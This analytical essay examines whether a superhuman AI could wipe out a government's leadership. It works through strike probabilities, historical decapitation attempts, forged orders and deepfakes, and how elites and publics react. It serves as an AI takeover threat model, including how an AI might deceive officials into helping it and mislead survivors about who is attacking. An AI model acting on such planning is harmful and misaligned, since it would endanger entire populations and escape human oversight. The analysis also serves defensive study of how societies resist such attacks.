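To remove a government's leaders and all their possible successors at once, an attacker would have to locate dozens or even hundreds of people at the same moment and reach them all before any could react. Past attackers have often failed to find even one. Of the five causes of failure, poor intelligence and striking leaders one after another seem most like limits of the attacker. A superhuman attacker would probably reduce both limits a great deal, but whether it could eliminate them depends partly on how many people it has to reach.

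### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft carried out fifty strikes on senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of them. *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target* (2003), gives this count, and the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) also lists fifty missions against leaders in the month from 19 March. Human Rights Watch (2006) later put the number at "more than 50". Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

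If each strike had had even a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, all fifty would have failed in only about one in 200 such campaigns. Either the real chances were lower, or the strikes shared some fault that made them fail together.

*Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (Jehl and Schmitt, 2004), a New York Times investigation, found several possible faults in the strike that opened the Iraq war. The target was Dora Farms, a compound near Baghdad where an Iraqi source had placed Saddam Hussein. The source used the Arabic word *manzul*, which could mean either a place of refuge or a bunker. A CIA officer translated it as bunker, and the Air Force mainly used bombs designed to penetrate one. Inspections after the war found no bunker. In 2004 the CIA still thought Saddam had probably been there, and two officials suggested he might have been above ground in a house that the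 bombs left standing.

Other strikes failed for more ordinary reasons. One senior officer told Jehl and Schmitt that the leaders' locations were "all just guesswork". Some reports may have been accurate but arrived too late, because the leaders kept moving. Others may have been lies from Iraqis the Americans had recruited as spies, or from officials who suspected that the Americans were listening. The Americans were also slow to notice when their strikes missed. On 7 April Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced the end of General Ali Hassan al-Majid's "reign of terror", but al-Majid was alive and stayed free until August. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that the military's process for assessing the results of its strikes was "broken".

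A much better analyst would have corrected some of this, perhaps by querying the translation, giving less weight to doubtful sources, and seeing after ten or fifteen failures that the method was not working. But the Americans also lacked access to the country. None of the 55 Iraqis on their most-wanted list was in custody before 13 April, four days after Baghdad fell. By June 2004, 43 of them were dead or in custody, and air strikes had killed none of the 43. The occupation made the difference, presumably because soldiers could search houses and question people. Even then, Saddam stayed free for eight months. An AI that began without an army would need another way to get the information those soldiers gathered.

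### What better analysis could not supply

Twenty-three years later, Israel had far better information about Iran's leaders. For much of the year before it killed Ali Khamenei, its intelligence services followed his meetings with his closest advisers, whom they called the Group of Five. "Almost every week they gathered", a security official told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said that new Iranian precautions set this work back only temporarily. In the June 2025 war, Israel adjusted its strike on the commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh after he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. An attacker can therefore still hit a target who moves if it updates its information quickly enough.

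Israel's informants and long preparation explain part of the difference from Iraq. Still, the comparison is good evidence that poor intelligence is mostly a limitation of the attacker, and that attackers can greatly reduce it without superhuman help.

Some of the limit would remain, because analysis can only work on facts that somebody has recorded or revealed. A minister may not have told anyone where he would go in an emergency, and may not have decided. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) argues more generally that even a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, which would still have to obey the laws of physics, could not predict everything that matters to us.

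Their argument rests on chaos, in which small uncertainties about a system grow exponentially over time. Weather forecasts, the standard example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another ten days would take another thousandfold improvement.

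Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in the same way. They have evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they say nobody yet knows whether the whole brain does. They also accept that overall patterns can be predictable even when particular events are not. An analyst might know that a general sleeps at home five nights a week without knowing whether he will tonight.

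Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Heninger also posted the essay, objected that a capable agent would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. One compared such an agent to an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where it can still be controlled. On this view, an attacker that can influence where a leader goes doesn't need to predict his movements. Russia did something like this in April 1996. Its forces had repeatedly failed to find the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, and a late change of cars had once saved him. As Pape recounts, an offer of mediated talks then exposed him, and Russian forces killed him.

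Other commenters replied that controlling a chaotic system requires continuing contact with it, and that people can make themselves harder to steer by leaving some decisions to chance. An analyst couldn't predict where a cabinet would meet if it chose the place by rolling dice, but might still find out once the ministers set out.

Unpredictability therefore gives a single leader little protection against an attacker who can watch him constantly, because the attacker only has to know where he is now and where he will be in the next few minutes. It protects a large group better, because a simultaneous strike requires every member to be where the attacker expects, and one person's unplanned errand can prevent that.

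### Serial and parallel attack

Instead of waiting for such a moment, an attacker could strike each leader whenever he became vulnerable, but the survivors would then have time to adapt. Warden's *Air Theory for the Twenty-First Century* describes how an enemy that has only one or two targets attacked each day can disperse the rest, strengthen the defences of likely next targets, concentrate its repair crews on the latest damage, and counterattack. The first strike on Iraq in 2003 came about fifteen hours before the main bombing began, so every Iraqi leader had some warning that he might be next.

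Warden proposed parallel attack, which meant striking so many vital targets at once that the enemy could neither defend nor repair them. He estimated that a state has only a few hundred strategically important targets, most of them expensive and hard to fix. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001) compares parallel attack to wiring light bulbs in parallel, so that current reaches them all at once instead of having to pass through each bulb to reach the next, as it does in series. Earlier air forces had mostly attacked in series because they had to destroy an enemy's radars, airfields and missile sites before they could safely attack more valuable targets. Stealth aircraft, and bombs accurate enough that one could replace many, removed much of that need.

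Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, writes that the plan covered more than 50 separate targets in the first 90 minutes and more than 150 in the first day. The American Eighth Air Force hit fewer targets in 1942 and 1943 combined. Deptula argues that the attacks came too fast for Iraq to repair its vital systems or find substitutes for them.

Szafranski (1995), an American air force colonel, was less impressed. In *Parallel War and Hyperwar*, he pointed out that the 1991 attacks were not simultaneous. The first had to hit Iraq's air defences, and the others followed one after another in a very short time. Planners also took so long to draw up each day's list of targets that the enemy had changed by the time the aircraft took off. Szafranski expected leaders to become harder to hit as communications improved, because they could direct a war from their homes or from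 another country. He also did not think the idea of simultaneous attack was new, since the American plan for nuclear war had applied much the same logic to Soviet leaders, forces and industry decades earlier.

An AI attacker might overcome the delay in planning, since it could presumably update its list of targets continuously, but it would still need enough weapons in the right places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep Strike* reports that in the 1990s General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century American forces might attack 1,500 targets in the first hour of a war. In February 2026 the United States and Israel together made nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours.

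The theory is also harder to apply to people because a single surviving minister may be able to appoint a new cabinet. Warden compared parallel attack to a death by a thousand cuts, in which it hardly matters if the victim deflects a few. That is reasonable for power stations, since one surviving station cannot rebuild the rest of the grid. But an attacker who wants to leave nobody with the authority to appoint a cabinet has to succeed against everyone who holds it.

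### The odds of a clean sweep

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt on each of N leaders, and each attempt has the same probability p of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance that another succeeds, the probability that no leader survives is p^N.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | All of 5 leaders | All of 40 leaders | All of 250 leaders |
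|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 in 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 95% | 77% | 13% | 3 in a million |
| 99% | 95% | 67% | 8% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 89% | 47% |

The group sizes come from the war on Iran: the Group of Five, the forty or so people killed on the first morning, and the other officials Israel said it had killed by late March. The 20 percent success rate is roughly the historical rate for attempts on national leaders. Reason's *Kill Joy* reports that 59 of the 298 attempts in Jones and Olken's data succeeded.

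A 95 percent success rate would be very high by that standard, and it would probably be enough to kill all of five targets. Against 250, it would almost certainly leave survivors, about a dozen on average. For an even chance of killing all 250, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent, or about one miss in 360 attempts. The length of the list matters a great deal for any attacker with a p below 1, but the sorting test conceals this because it assumes a perfect attacker, whose p is 1.

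A second round of strikes would help greatly if nothing had changed since the first. At 95 percent per attempt, each leader has a 1 in 400 chance of surviving two attempts, and the chance of killing all 250 rises from 3 in a million to about 53 percent. But if the survivors use the time between rounds to go into hiding, and the success rate in the second round drops to 50 percent, the chance of killing everyone is only about 0.18 percent. Both figures assume that the attacker knows who survived, which the Americans in Iraq often did not, and that nobody has replaced the dead.

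The formula gives the odds of killing every leader, but the attacker may not need to kill them all. If each of forty leaders has a 95 percent chance of being killed, there is about a two-in-three chance that no more than two survive. If those two run minor ministries, such as culture and fisheries, the government might be helpless for days. An attacker who wanted only a few days of confusion could therefore succeed far more often than the odds in the table.

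### Meetings and promotions

Leaders spend much of their time together, so their chances of surviving an attack are not independent. The forty or so people killed on the first morning in Iran were at three places, which in effect reduced N from forty to three. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of being right about each place, and everyone at a place it hits dies, its chance of killing all forty is 86 percent, compared with 13 percent if they were at forty separate places.

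Some people will survive a strike on the right building, as Mojtaba Khamenei did. If each of the forty has a 1 percent chance of surviving this way, the attacker's chance of killing them all falls from 86 to 57 percent, which is still more than four times the chance with forty separate attempts. But if the attacker is wrong about a meeting, everyone who was supposed to be there lives, so gathering makes both total success and total failure more likely. A fault shared by every strike has a similar effect, and may be why the Americans failed in all fifty of their attempts in Iraq.

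Governments can control whether their leaders gather in one place more easily than they can control an enemy's intelligence. Keeping leaders apart causes little more than inconvenience and, judging by the formula, can help more than a large improvement in protecting any one of them. But governments sometimes forget to do it, as Iran's did in February 2026, and a patient attacker could wait for a similar lapse.

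Promotion helps the defenders because it adds to the number of people the attacker must kill. Suppose each of the forty leaders has two deputies who could take over. The attacker now has 120 people to kill, and if each attempt independently has a 95 percent chance of success, its chance of killing them all is about 1 in 500. Even at 99 percent per attempt, it is only about 30 percent. Below the deputies are officials whom nobody has named as successors but who might step forward if everyone above them were dead. The attacker cannot list all of them in advance, because in some cases neither they nor their colleagues know that they would do so. Others might not obey these officials, but killing everyone on a list, however long, may still leave the country with someone to lead it.

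The difficulty of striking every leader at once depends partly on the attacker's abilities and partly on how the society distributes authority. A superhuman attacker could probably strike a small group almost simultaneously, especially if its members had gathered. The attacker's advantage would shrink as authority spread to more people in more places.

### Every government at once

An attacker who feared that foreign governments would help its victim might try to disable all of them in the same attack. The United Nations has 193 member states. If the attack had a 99 percent chance of disabling each government, and the results were independent, the chance of disabling all 193 would be about 14 percent. On average, about two governments would survive.

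A 99 percent chance of disabling a government is already very demanding. If it meant killing forty people in separate attempts, each attempt could fail only about once in 4,000 tries. Summits bring presidents and prime ministers together, but most of their colleagues stay at home. No single moment suits every capital either, since officials in one are asleep while those in another are at work. Striking each country when it is most vulnerable would mean striking at different times, which would warn the countries not yet hit.

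A pessimist could reply that most of the 193 governments would not matter. If only ten had the means to stop the attacker, a 99 percent chance of success against each would give it about a 90 percent chance of disabling all ten. Any surviving governments would also have to work out what was happening and be able to respond. Two small states with intact cabinets might have little power over computers on another continent, while one large country with working armed forces might have a great deal.

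## Cutting or forging communications

Leaders who survive an attack can lead only if their orders reach people who believe them. On 20 July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb also tried to take control of communications. One of them, the head of signals, tried to cut off communications with Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, while others in Berlin told military commands that Hitler was dead. Parts of the plan worked for a few hours, and troops in Paris arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and its security service. But Hitler was alive, and his headquarters was not completely cut off. When Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government quarter in Berlin, went to see the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, Goebbels put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and turned his men against the plotters.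 The coup had failed by about midnight.

The plotters needed to block Hitler's orders, or at least delay them until they controlled Berlin, and to get soldiers to obey forged ones. Attackers have long tried to block and delay orders, mostly with bombs and jamming. Pessimists expect AI to help most with forgery, because software can now imitate a voice like the one Remer trusted.

### Orders that arrive late or never

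Leaders can get by with very little communication, which is why attempts to isolate them have usually failed. As Pape argued, a strategic order can be short and can travel by several routes, so an attacker has to close all of them. In 1991, after nearly six weeks of war, Iraq's government could still order its army out of Kuwait, and announced the withdrawal on Baghdad radio. Suppose a capital has six independent links to its army, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of cutting each one. There is still about a one-in-four chance that at least one link survives. (Real links often share a power supply or a telephone exchange, so the attacker's odds may be better than that.)

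AI could make it easier to cut the links that depend on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened, simulated company network in every run they completed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out that the network was small, that nobody was responding to the intrusion, and that a setup error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. A national command system differs from this test because it has people watching it and can fall back on couriers.

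Delaying orders is easier than stopping them, because the attacker does not have to block every route. The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran offers some evidence of the effects of delay and confusion. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), by two Brazilian military researchers, describes how Israel's killing of Iranian commanders left posts vacant and the command structure in chaos. Iran launched twelve waves of missiles and drones, which became less coordinated and less effective as the war went on. The researchers accept that the loss of launchers, radars and depots could also explain the decline. The disruption may have made Iran's response much worse, but Iran still fired its first wave on the night of the first attack and its last one minutes before the fighting stopped.

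### Forged leaders

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake video, forged with AI, appeared on a Ukrainian news website. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. According to Brookings' *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), the video spread quickly on social media, but Zelensky's office, which had warned of such a fake before the war, disowned it at once. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) describes it as poorly made and reports experts' warnings that later deepfakes would be better. There is no sign that any Ukrainian unit surrendered because of it.

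The video's failure is weak evidence about what a superhuman forger could do. The video looked bad, which better software can fix. More importantly, the real president was alive and free to respond, which he could not have done if the forgers had also killed him or cut him off. A forgery would be most dangerous if the attacker had already silenced the real leader, and none of the well-known deepfakes of leaders was released in that situation.

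A fake audio clip from the Philippines came closer to a forged order. In the clip, which appeared in April 2024, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. seemed to direct the armed forces to act against China. Zagrusvon (2025), a dissertation on the incident, reports that the authorities treated the clip as a national-security concern. But its makers had laid it over pictures of the South China Sea for the public to watch. Generals don't expect to receive orders that way, and no attack on China followed.

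Since then, forgers in the war in Ukraine seem to have turned to smaller fakes in much larger numbers. Francesco Cavalli, the founder of the deepfake-detection company Sensity, told Euronews (2026) that "the old fear was one fake video of a president" and that thousands of synthetic videos now target smaller audiences. Many show supposed Ukrainian soldiers saying that their only way out of the war is to abandon their posts. An AFP analysis for the fact-checking network GADMO (2026) found dozens of AI-generated images and videos of soldiers surrendering or weeping during the battle for Pokrovsk, often with millions of views. The Ukrainian Week cites a Ukrainian count of 191 Russian information operations using AI since the start of 2025.

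These numbers measure how many fakes there were and how many people watched them, not whether any soldier behaved differently. Sensity's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* holds that the fakes aimed at Ukrainian troops are meant to wear them down and undermine trust in their commanders, not to cause immediate disobedience. None of these accounts describes an army obeying a forged leader, though a government whose army had done so would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

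An experiment with NATO gives the pessimist stronger evidence. In late 2025 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, put fabricated material into a realistic war scenario for experienced military planners. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favour of a single fake news video, and ordered military action because of it. The company's account leaves out how many planners took part and how many were fooled, and the company profits from alarm about deepfakes. Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker able to mislead a commander might not need to impersonate one.

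Even a flawless forgery has to be believable, because people who cannot tell a fake from a real message have to consider how likely the message was in the first place. Suppose a president orders a surrender once and the enemy forges that order twenty times. An officer who receives one of these orders should think it has only about a 5 percent chance of being genuine. But if the enemy hides twenty forgeries among 10,000 real routine orders, the officer should be 99.8 percent confident in each, and will probably obey the fakes. Perfect forgery would therefore work best on orders that matter little individually, although enough small deceptions might add up to serious confusion.

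A flood of forgeries could block genuine orders even if nobody believed them. The law scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* cites research published in the American Political Science Review in 2025, which found that politicians facing a scandal gained support by falsely calling it misinformation. That research mostly concerned text, and voters judging a scandal are in a very different position from officers receiving orders. But an officer who has learned to ignore fake surrender videos might also ignore a real order to surrender.

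Armies can protect themselves with checks that do not depend on how a message looks or sounds, such as codes agreed beforehand or a visit from someone the commander knows. An attacker inside the network might defeat some of these checks, and the more reliable ones tend to be slow. A general who insists on seeing a trusted messenger before acting is hard to fool, but an attacker can easily delay the general's response.

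### Iran's provincial commands

A unit that already knows what to do needs fewer orders, which leaves an attacker fewer to block or forge. Iran has organised much of its military around this principle, which it calls "mosaic defence". The Soufan Center (2026) cites an analysis tracing the doctrine to Iran's study of American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on highly centralised regimes often shifted the advantage within weeks. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the IRGC formally outlined the doctrine in 2005 and reorganised itself into 31 provincial commands in 2008, to avoid the rapid collapse that Saddam Hussein's centralised command had suffered.

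Each command has its own intelligence apparatus, supply chain and stocks of missiles and drones, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026). It is also authorised to act on general instructions issued in advance, without waiting for orders from Tehran. On 1 March 2026, the day after Ali Khamenei's death, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called Iran's military units "independent and somehow isolated" (quoted in Chandravanshi, *What Is Iran's Mosaic Defense Doctrine*).

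The wars of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. By June 2025 the provincial commands had existed for seventeen years, yet Iran's response became disorganised after Israel killed its commanders. Small Wars Journal argues that the doctrine took effect only in the second war, partly because the American build-up gave Iran time to plan. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Guards expected to lose their leaders and had delegated authority far down the ranks before the February attack. Iran then lost far more of its leadership than in June, and American operations disrupted its communications on the first day, but it kept attacking several countries at once.

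This is decent evidence that delegated authority works, although Iran had eight months to make other preparations. The comparison also suggests that officers need to know before the attack that they have permission to act and what that permission covers, even if the organisation is right on paper.

The doctrine dealt with a familiar kind of enemy, which probably helped. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told RFE/RL that the doctrine is meant to help provincial forces defend against an outside invader. Instructions written in advance can cover only situations somebody foresaw, and an AI attack may not be one of them.

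### The costs of acting alone

Forces that can fight without their leaders may still fight badly. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) argues that Iran's decentralised forces could keep firing for a long time without achieving much. Thirty-one commands making separate decisions would presumably struggle to concentrate their missiles on one target or save them for a better moment. Besides delegating, Iran created a Defence Council after the June 2025 war to speed up wartime decisions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026). The report adds that Mojtaba Khamenei used a round of appointments that month to formalise the military hierarchy.

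Local commanders may also start fights that their government does not want. The Jerusalem Post warned that Iran's mid-ranking officers now had the power to attack neighbouring states and might widen the war by miscalculation. Within days of the first strikes, Iran fired on Turkey, a NATO member. Iranian forces also reportedly struck port facilities in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. bne IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* reports that analysts speculate a provincial or regional command did this on standing instructions. They may be right, but a government that had ordered such an attack might also want people to blame a local officer.

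It may be harder still to make such forces stop. Modern Diplomacy predicted "a military operating under pre-delegated authority with no one capable of recalling it". That did not happen in Iran, which agreed to a ceasefire in April and later extended it, and could hardly have done so if its provincial commands had kept firing. By the time of the ceasefire, though, Iran had a new supreme leader and had had more than a month to restore contact with its forces.

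In 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio and also sent princes to army headquarters overseas to confirm it in person. Even that did not get every soldier to surrender. Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, had orders never to surrender, and dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks. He gave up only in 1974, when his former commander flew to the island and relieved him of duty. Onoda could carry on without instructions, and his distrust protected him from forgeries, but it also kept him from believing genuine news for 29 years. An attacker who wanted a country to submit would have to persuade people like Onoda, and killing the commanders they trusted would make that harder.

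Under the sorting test, a perfect attacker could close every channel and imitate every voice, so the survival of communications and the poor quality of past forgeries are mostly attacker's limits. The structural limit is how much people can do without orders and how they check the orders they get. This protection is most useful in the first hours, when a fast attacker would hope to find everyone waiting for instructions. It weakens with time, because isolated units eventually need supplies, news and someone to decide how the war should end. A government could give the operators of power grids or data centres similar permission to act alone in an emergency, but it would have to accept that some would use it by mistake.

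## Successors, elites and popular rallying

Hosni Mubarak of Egypt intended his son Gamal to succeed him, and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe seemed to have the same plan for his wife, Grace. Both heirs survived, but neither took office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, note that many observers think Gamal's prospects set off the elite unrest that preceded Mubarak's fall in 2011, and that Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe because of his apparent efforts to promote Grace. So a surviving successor must still be acceptable to the people who control the soldiers and the money. An attacker might leave a state leaderless without killing every candidate, if the survivors could not agree on which of them should lead.

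To agree on a successor, officials partly have to guess whom the others will support. A general who backs the losing candidate may lose his job or his life, so he wants to back the one the other generals will choose. An established procedure makes this easy because everyone knows whom it will produce. Without one, officials still have good reason to settle on somebody. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that when an autocrat dies in office, the elite look for a consensus candidate who will protect their perks of power. This may be why even highly personal dictatorships survive the leader's death about 80 percent of the time, a figure from an interview in Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023). But most of those deaths, like Stalin's and Mao's, left the other officials alive to bargain.

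### Why crowds need insiders

Insiders have historically been more dangerous to rulers than crowds have. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders in one dataset who lost power irregularly. The balance has shifted since the Cold War. In the 1960s and 1970s, coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, put the share at under 10 percent for the decade up to 2012. Revolts removed a quarter of those who lost office between 2010 and 2012. Among rulers who had lasted at least twenty years, revolts have removed 24 percent and coups 10 percent since the Cold War.

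These counts overstate how independent crowds are. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that when a mass protest brings down a ruler, it is usually because the security forces refused to protect him or stepped in to remove him. In 2011 the armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, and both countries' rulers fell within weeks. Syria's largely clan-based and very loyal security services defended the regime, which lasted another thirteen years. A crowd can give insiders a reason to defect, but it has little chance against security forces that stay united.

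Elites can also turn against a ruler without turning against the regime. Officers who stage a coup often want to keep the system and run it themselves. Such a coup would be a failure for an attacker who wants the state to collapse, and it might leave the country with a more capable leader.

### Germany in 1944 and 1945

The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 needed other officers to change sides, but many were waiting to see who would win. General Friedrich Fromm commanded the Reserve Army, which the plotters meant to use to seize power. When he learned by telephone that Hitler was alive, he refused to help, and that night he had several leading plotters shot. Toprani and Prochnicki, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, think such a plot would have had even less chance in 1940, just after the fall of France, when Hitler still seemed to be succeeding.

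Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, and organised resistance ended within about a week. Officials who had been executing soldiers and civilians for trying to surrender now gave up, fled or killed themselves. No guerrilla movement rose against the occupiers. Toprani and Prochnicki attribute this to the structure of the Nazi state, in which the army, the SS, the party and the regional bosses drew their power from access to Hitler and had little authority of their own.

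That explanation is plausible, but Hitler's death coincided with total defeat. Soviet troops were fighting a few hundred metres from his bunker when he died, and Allied armies held most of the country. Germany would probably have surrendered within weeks even if he had lived. The regime also had some capacity to replace him. Hitler had named Admiral Karl Dönitz to follow him as head of state, and most German forces obeyed when Dönitz's government surrendered, though they probably would not have fought on for him.

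### Chechnya and Venezuela

After Russian forces killed Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996, his vice-president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, took over leadership of Chechnya's war for independence. Yandarbiyev signed a ceasefire in Moscow five weeks later, but it soon broke down. In August, Chechen fighters under their chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov, retook the capital, Grozny, from a larger Russian force. By the end of that month, Russia had agreed to withdraw.

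Pape regards this as the most instructive precedent for the killing of Ali Khamenei. He argues that Dudayev's death made him a martyr and passed power to commanders who were less constrained by negotiation and readier to escalate. The resistance did not collapse, but Yandarbiyev was negotiating within weeks, and Maskhadov signed the August agreement. Chechens had also been fighting for sixteen months and had seen Russian bombs destroy much of Grozny, so they were already angry before Dudayev died. Chechnya is therefore good evidence of what a ready successor can do, but weaker evidence that killing a leader makes people fight harder.

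In Venezuela, too, a deputy took over at once, but with the opposite result. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and put up little resistance to American demands. She met President Trump in New York on 22 September, and T13's *Donald Trump y Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) describes a turn from confrontation to cooperation centred on oil. Chaparro Rincón (2026) reported for the news agency EFE that in November Rodríguez and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, agreed to resume the military cooperation that Hugo Chávez had ended in 2005. By then Washington already had highly beneficial economic arrangements with her government, according to Sheldon's LatinNews briefing *VENEZUELA* (2026).

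Most of the old regime stayed in place. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Limits of Leadership Decapitation* describes it as a network of military commanders, intelligence services, politicians and illicit finance that never depended on Maduro alone. Rodríguez dismissed the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, but had not directly challenged the most entrenched figures, such as Diosdado Cabello, who kept his influence over internal security. The article counts this as a failure because removing Maduro did not transform the system. For an attacker who wanted concessions, removing him succeeded, partly because the system survived. Rodríguez could deliver what Washington wanted only because officials and officers still obeyed their government.

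A deputy whom others will follow can therefore help the attacker as well as the defender. Chechnya and Venezuela both had one, so the different outcomes probably depended more on what the attackers demanded. Russia wanted the Chechens to give up independence, which many of them were willing to die for. The United States wanted oil deals and cooperation, and it let most Venezuelan officials keep their positions. It had also just shown that it could seize a president who refused.

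### Iranians after Khamenei

On the first day of the 2026 war, Trump urged Iranians to "take over your government" (Jackson, 2026, *An Unlearned Lesson*). They did not, although many had no wish to defend the government.

Reporters found Iranians celebrating, grieving and afraid. *Khamenei's death* (DW, 2026) described mixed reactions in a polarised country the day after the strike. In *Iranians React With Hope, Celebration, Fear, Uncertainty to Death of Supreme Leader* (The SAIS Observer, 2026), a dissident said that some of Khamenei's opponents welcomed his death but objected that foreigners rather than Iranians had killed him. His supporters mourned him in public, and some were still denouncing compromise at his funeral in July.

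The best figures come from GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, which surveyed more than 31,000 people inside Iran in late June. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports that 24 percent said Khamenei's killing had upset them, 52 percent said it had not, and 24 percent had no opinion. Sixty percent were pleased that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic. About 42 percent considered the attack military aggression against Iran, and about 42 percent did not. Asked about their main worries, about 60 percent chose the regime's survival and continued repression, and only 18 percent chose a return to war.

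GAMAAN recruited respondents through VPN services, which Iranians use to get round censorship. The American Foreign Policy Council warns that such a sample may lean towards younger, more educated and more urban people. Maleki weighted the results to match the literate population aged 15 and over, but demographic weighting cannot fully correct the sample if supporters of the regime have less need for a VPN. Even so, if the killing had upset twice as many Iranians as the survey suggests, slightly less than half the country would have been upset.

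The survey shows little sign of a rally around the government. The share of respondents who preferred an Islamic Republic to other political systems had fallen by about seven points in a year, to 13 percent. Support for foreign military intervention had also fallen, from 46 percent before the war, by respondents' own recollection, to about 42 percent. The survey took place almost four months after the war started, so it could have missed a brief surge of loyalty in March.

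The regime thus seems to have survived without much popular support. About a quarter of respondents said they had joined the protests of January 2026, which the security forces put down with mass killings and arrests. Their willingness to carry out those orders suggested that they were unlikely to defect in March. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz had found that agreement among the elite about using repression was the key factor common to long-serving autocrats who died in power. In April The SAIS Observer reported signs of unease in Iran's conscript army, but no mass defections. So Iran fits the argument that elites matter more than the public, and offers less support for the idea that an attack from outside unites a nation behind its rulers.

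### How often people rally

The best-known rally followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's approval rose by 34 points within days, to 85 percent, and reached 90 percent a week later, according to The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. It took more than two years to return to its earlier level. The rally was unusually large. Franklin Roosevelt, for comparison, gained only 12 points after Pearl Harbor. Rallies can also fade before they help a leader win re-election. Bush's father had 89 percent approval at the end of the 1991 Gulf War and lost the next election twenty months later.

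Most crises produce nothing like this. *Rally round the flag*, a book about American public opinion, notes that relatively few wars and security crises have generated rallies. Outside the United States, *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) used 34,118 survey responses to estimate how 46 military disputes between states had affected approval of leaders in 27 countries, and found that the disputes lowered approval on average. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) pooled evidence on jihadist attacks and found no significant average change in trust in any institution it examined. It concluded that much of the earlier European evidence for rallies came from a few exceptional cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

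But many of these disputes and attacks were far smaller than an attempt to destroy a government. Leaders had also chosen to start some of the disputes, which voters may punish. Support for President Zelensky rose sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a closer parallel to an attack on a whole state. Nearly all this research also measures approval of a living leader. A decapitated country needs people to support a replacement they may hardly know, and we cannot infer from these approval ratings whether they would.

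Together, the studies suggest that rallies are most likely when an attack is large, clearly comes from outside, and hits a country whose people broadly accept their government. A superhuman attacker would have some influence over the first two conditions.

### An enemy nobody can join

One optimistic argument is that people would have less reason to defect to an AI than to a human attacker. The Aztecs' neighbours joined the Spaniards because they expected to gain from it, and Venezuelan officials could expect to keep their posts. An official who helped an AI destroy human government would have no such assurance, and no friendly country to retire to if things went wrong. People who otherwise disagree might also easily agree that a machine should not rule them.

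The nearest real example of a threat that nobody could join is a disease. According to The Loop, trust in governments rose in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, which suggests that people can rally against something that is not human. But people also turned against one another over lockdowns and vaccines, and some denied that there was an emergency. People who share an enemy may still disagree about what to do, and after a decapitation they would need to agree quickly.

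The argument also assumes that people know who is attacking them. An AI that acted through hired people or false identities could lead survivors to blame a neighbouring state or a domestic rival. They might then rally against the wrong enemy, which would be worse for them than not rallying. An official could also help an AI without deciding to betray humanity, because he might believe he was helping a foreign intelligence service, a company or one faction in a succession struggle, all of which people have willingly helped before.

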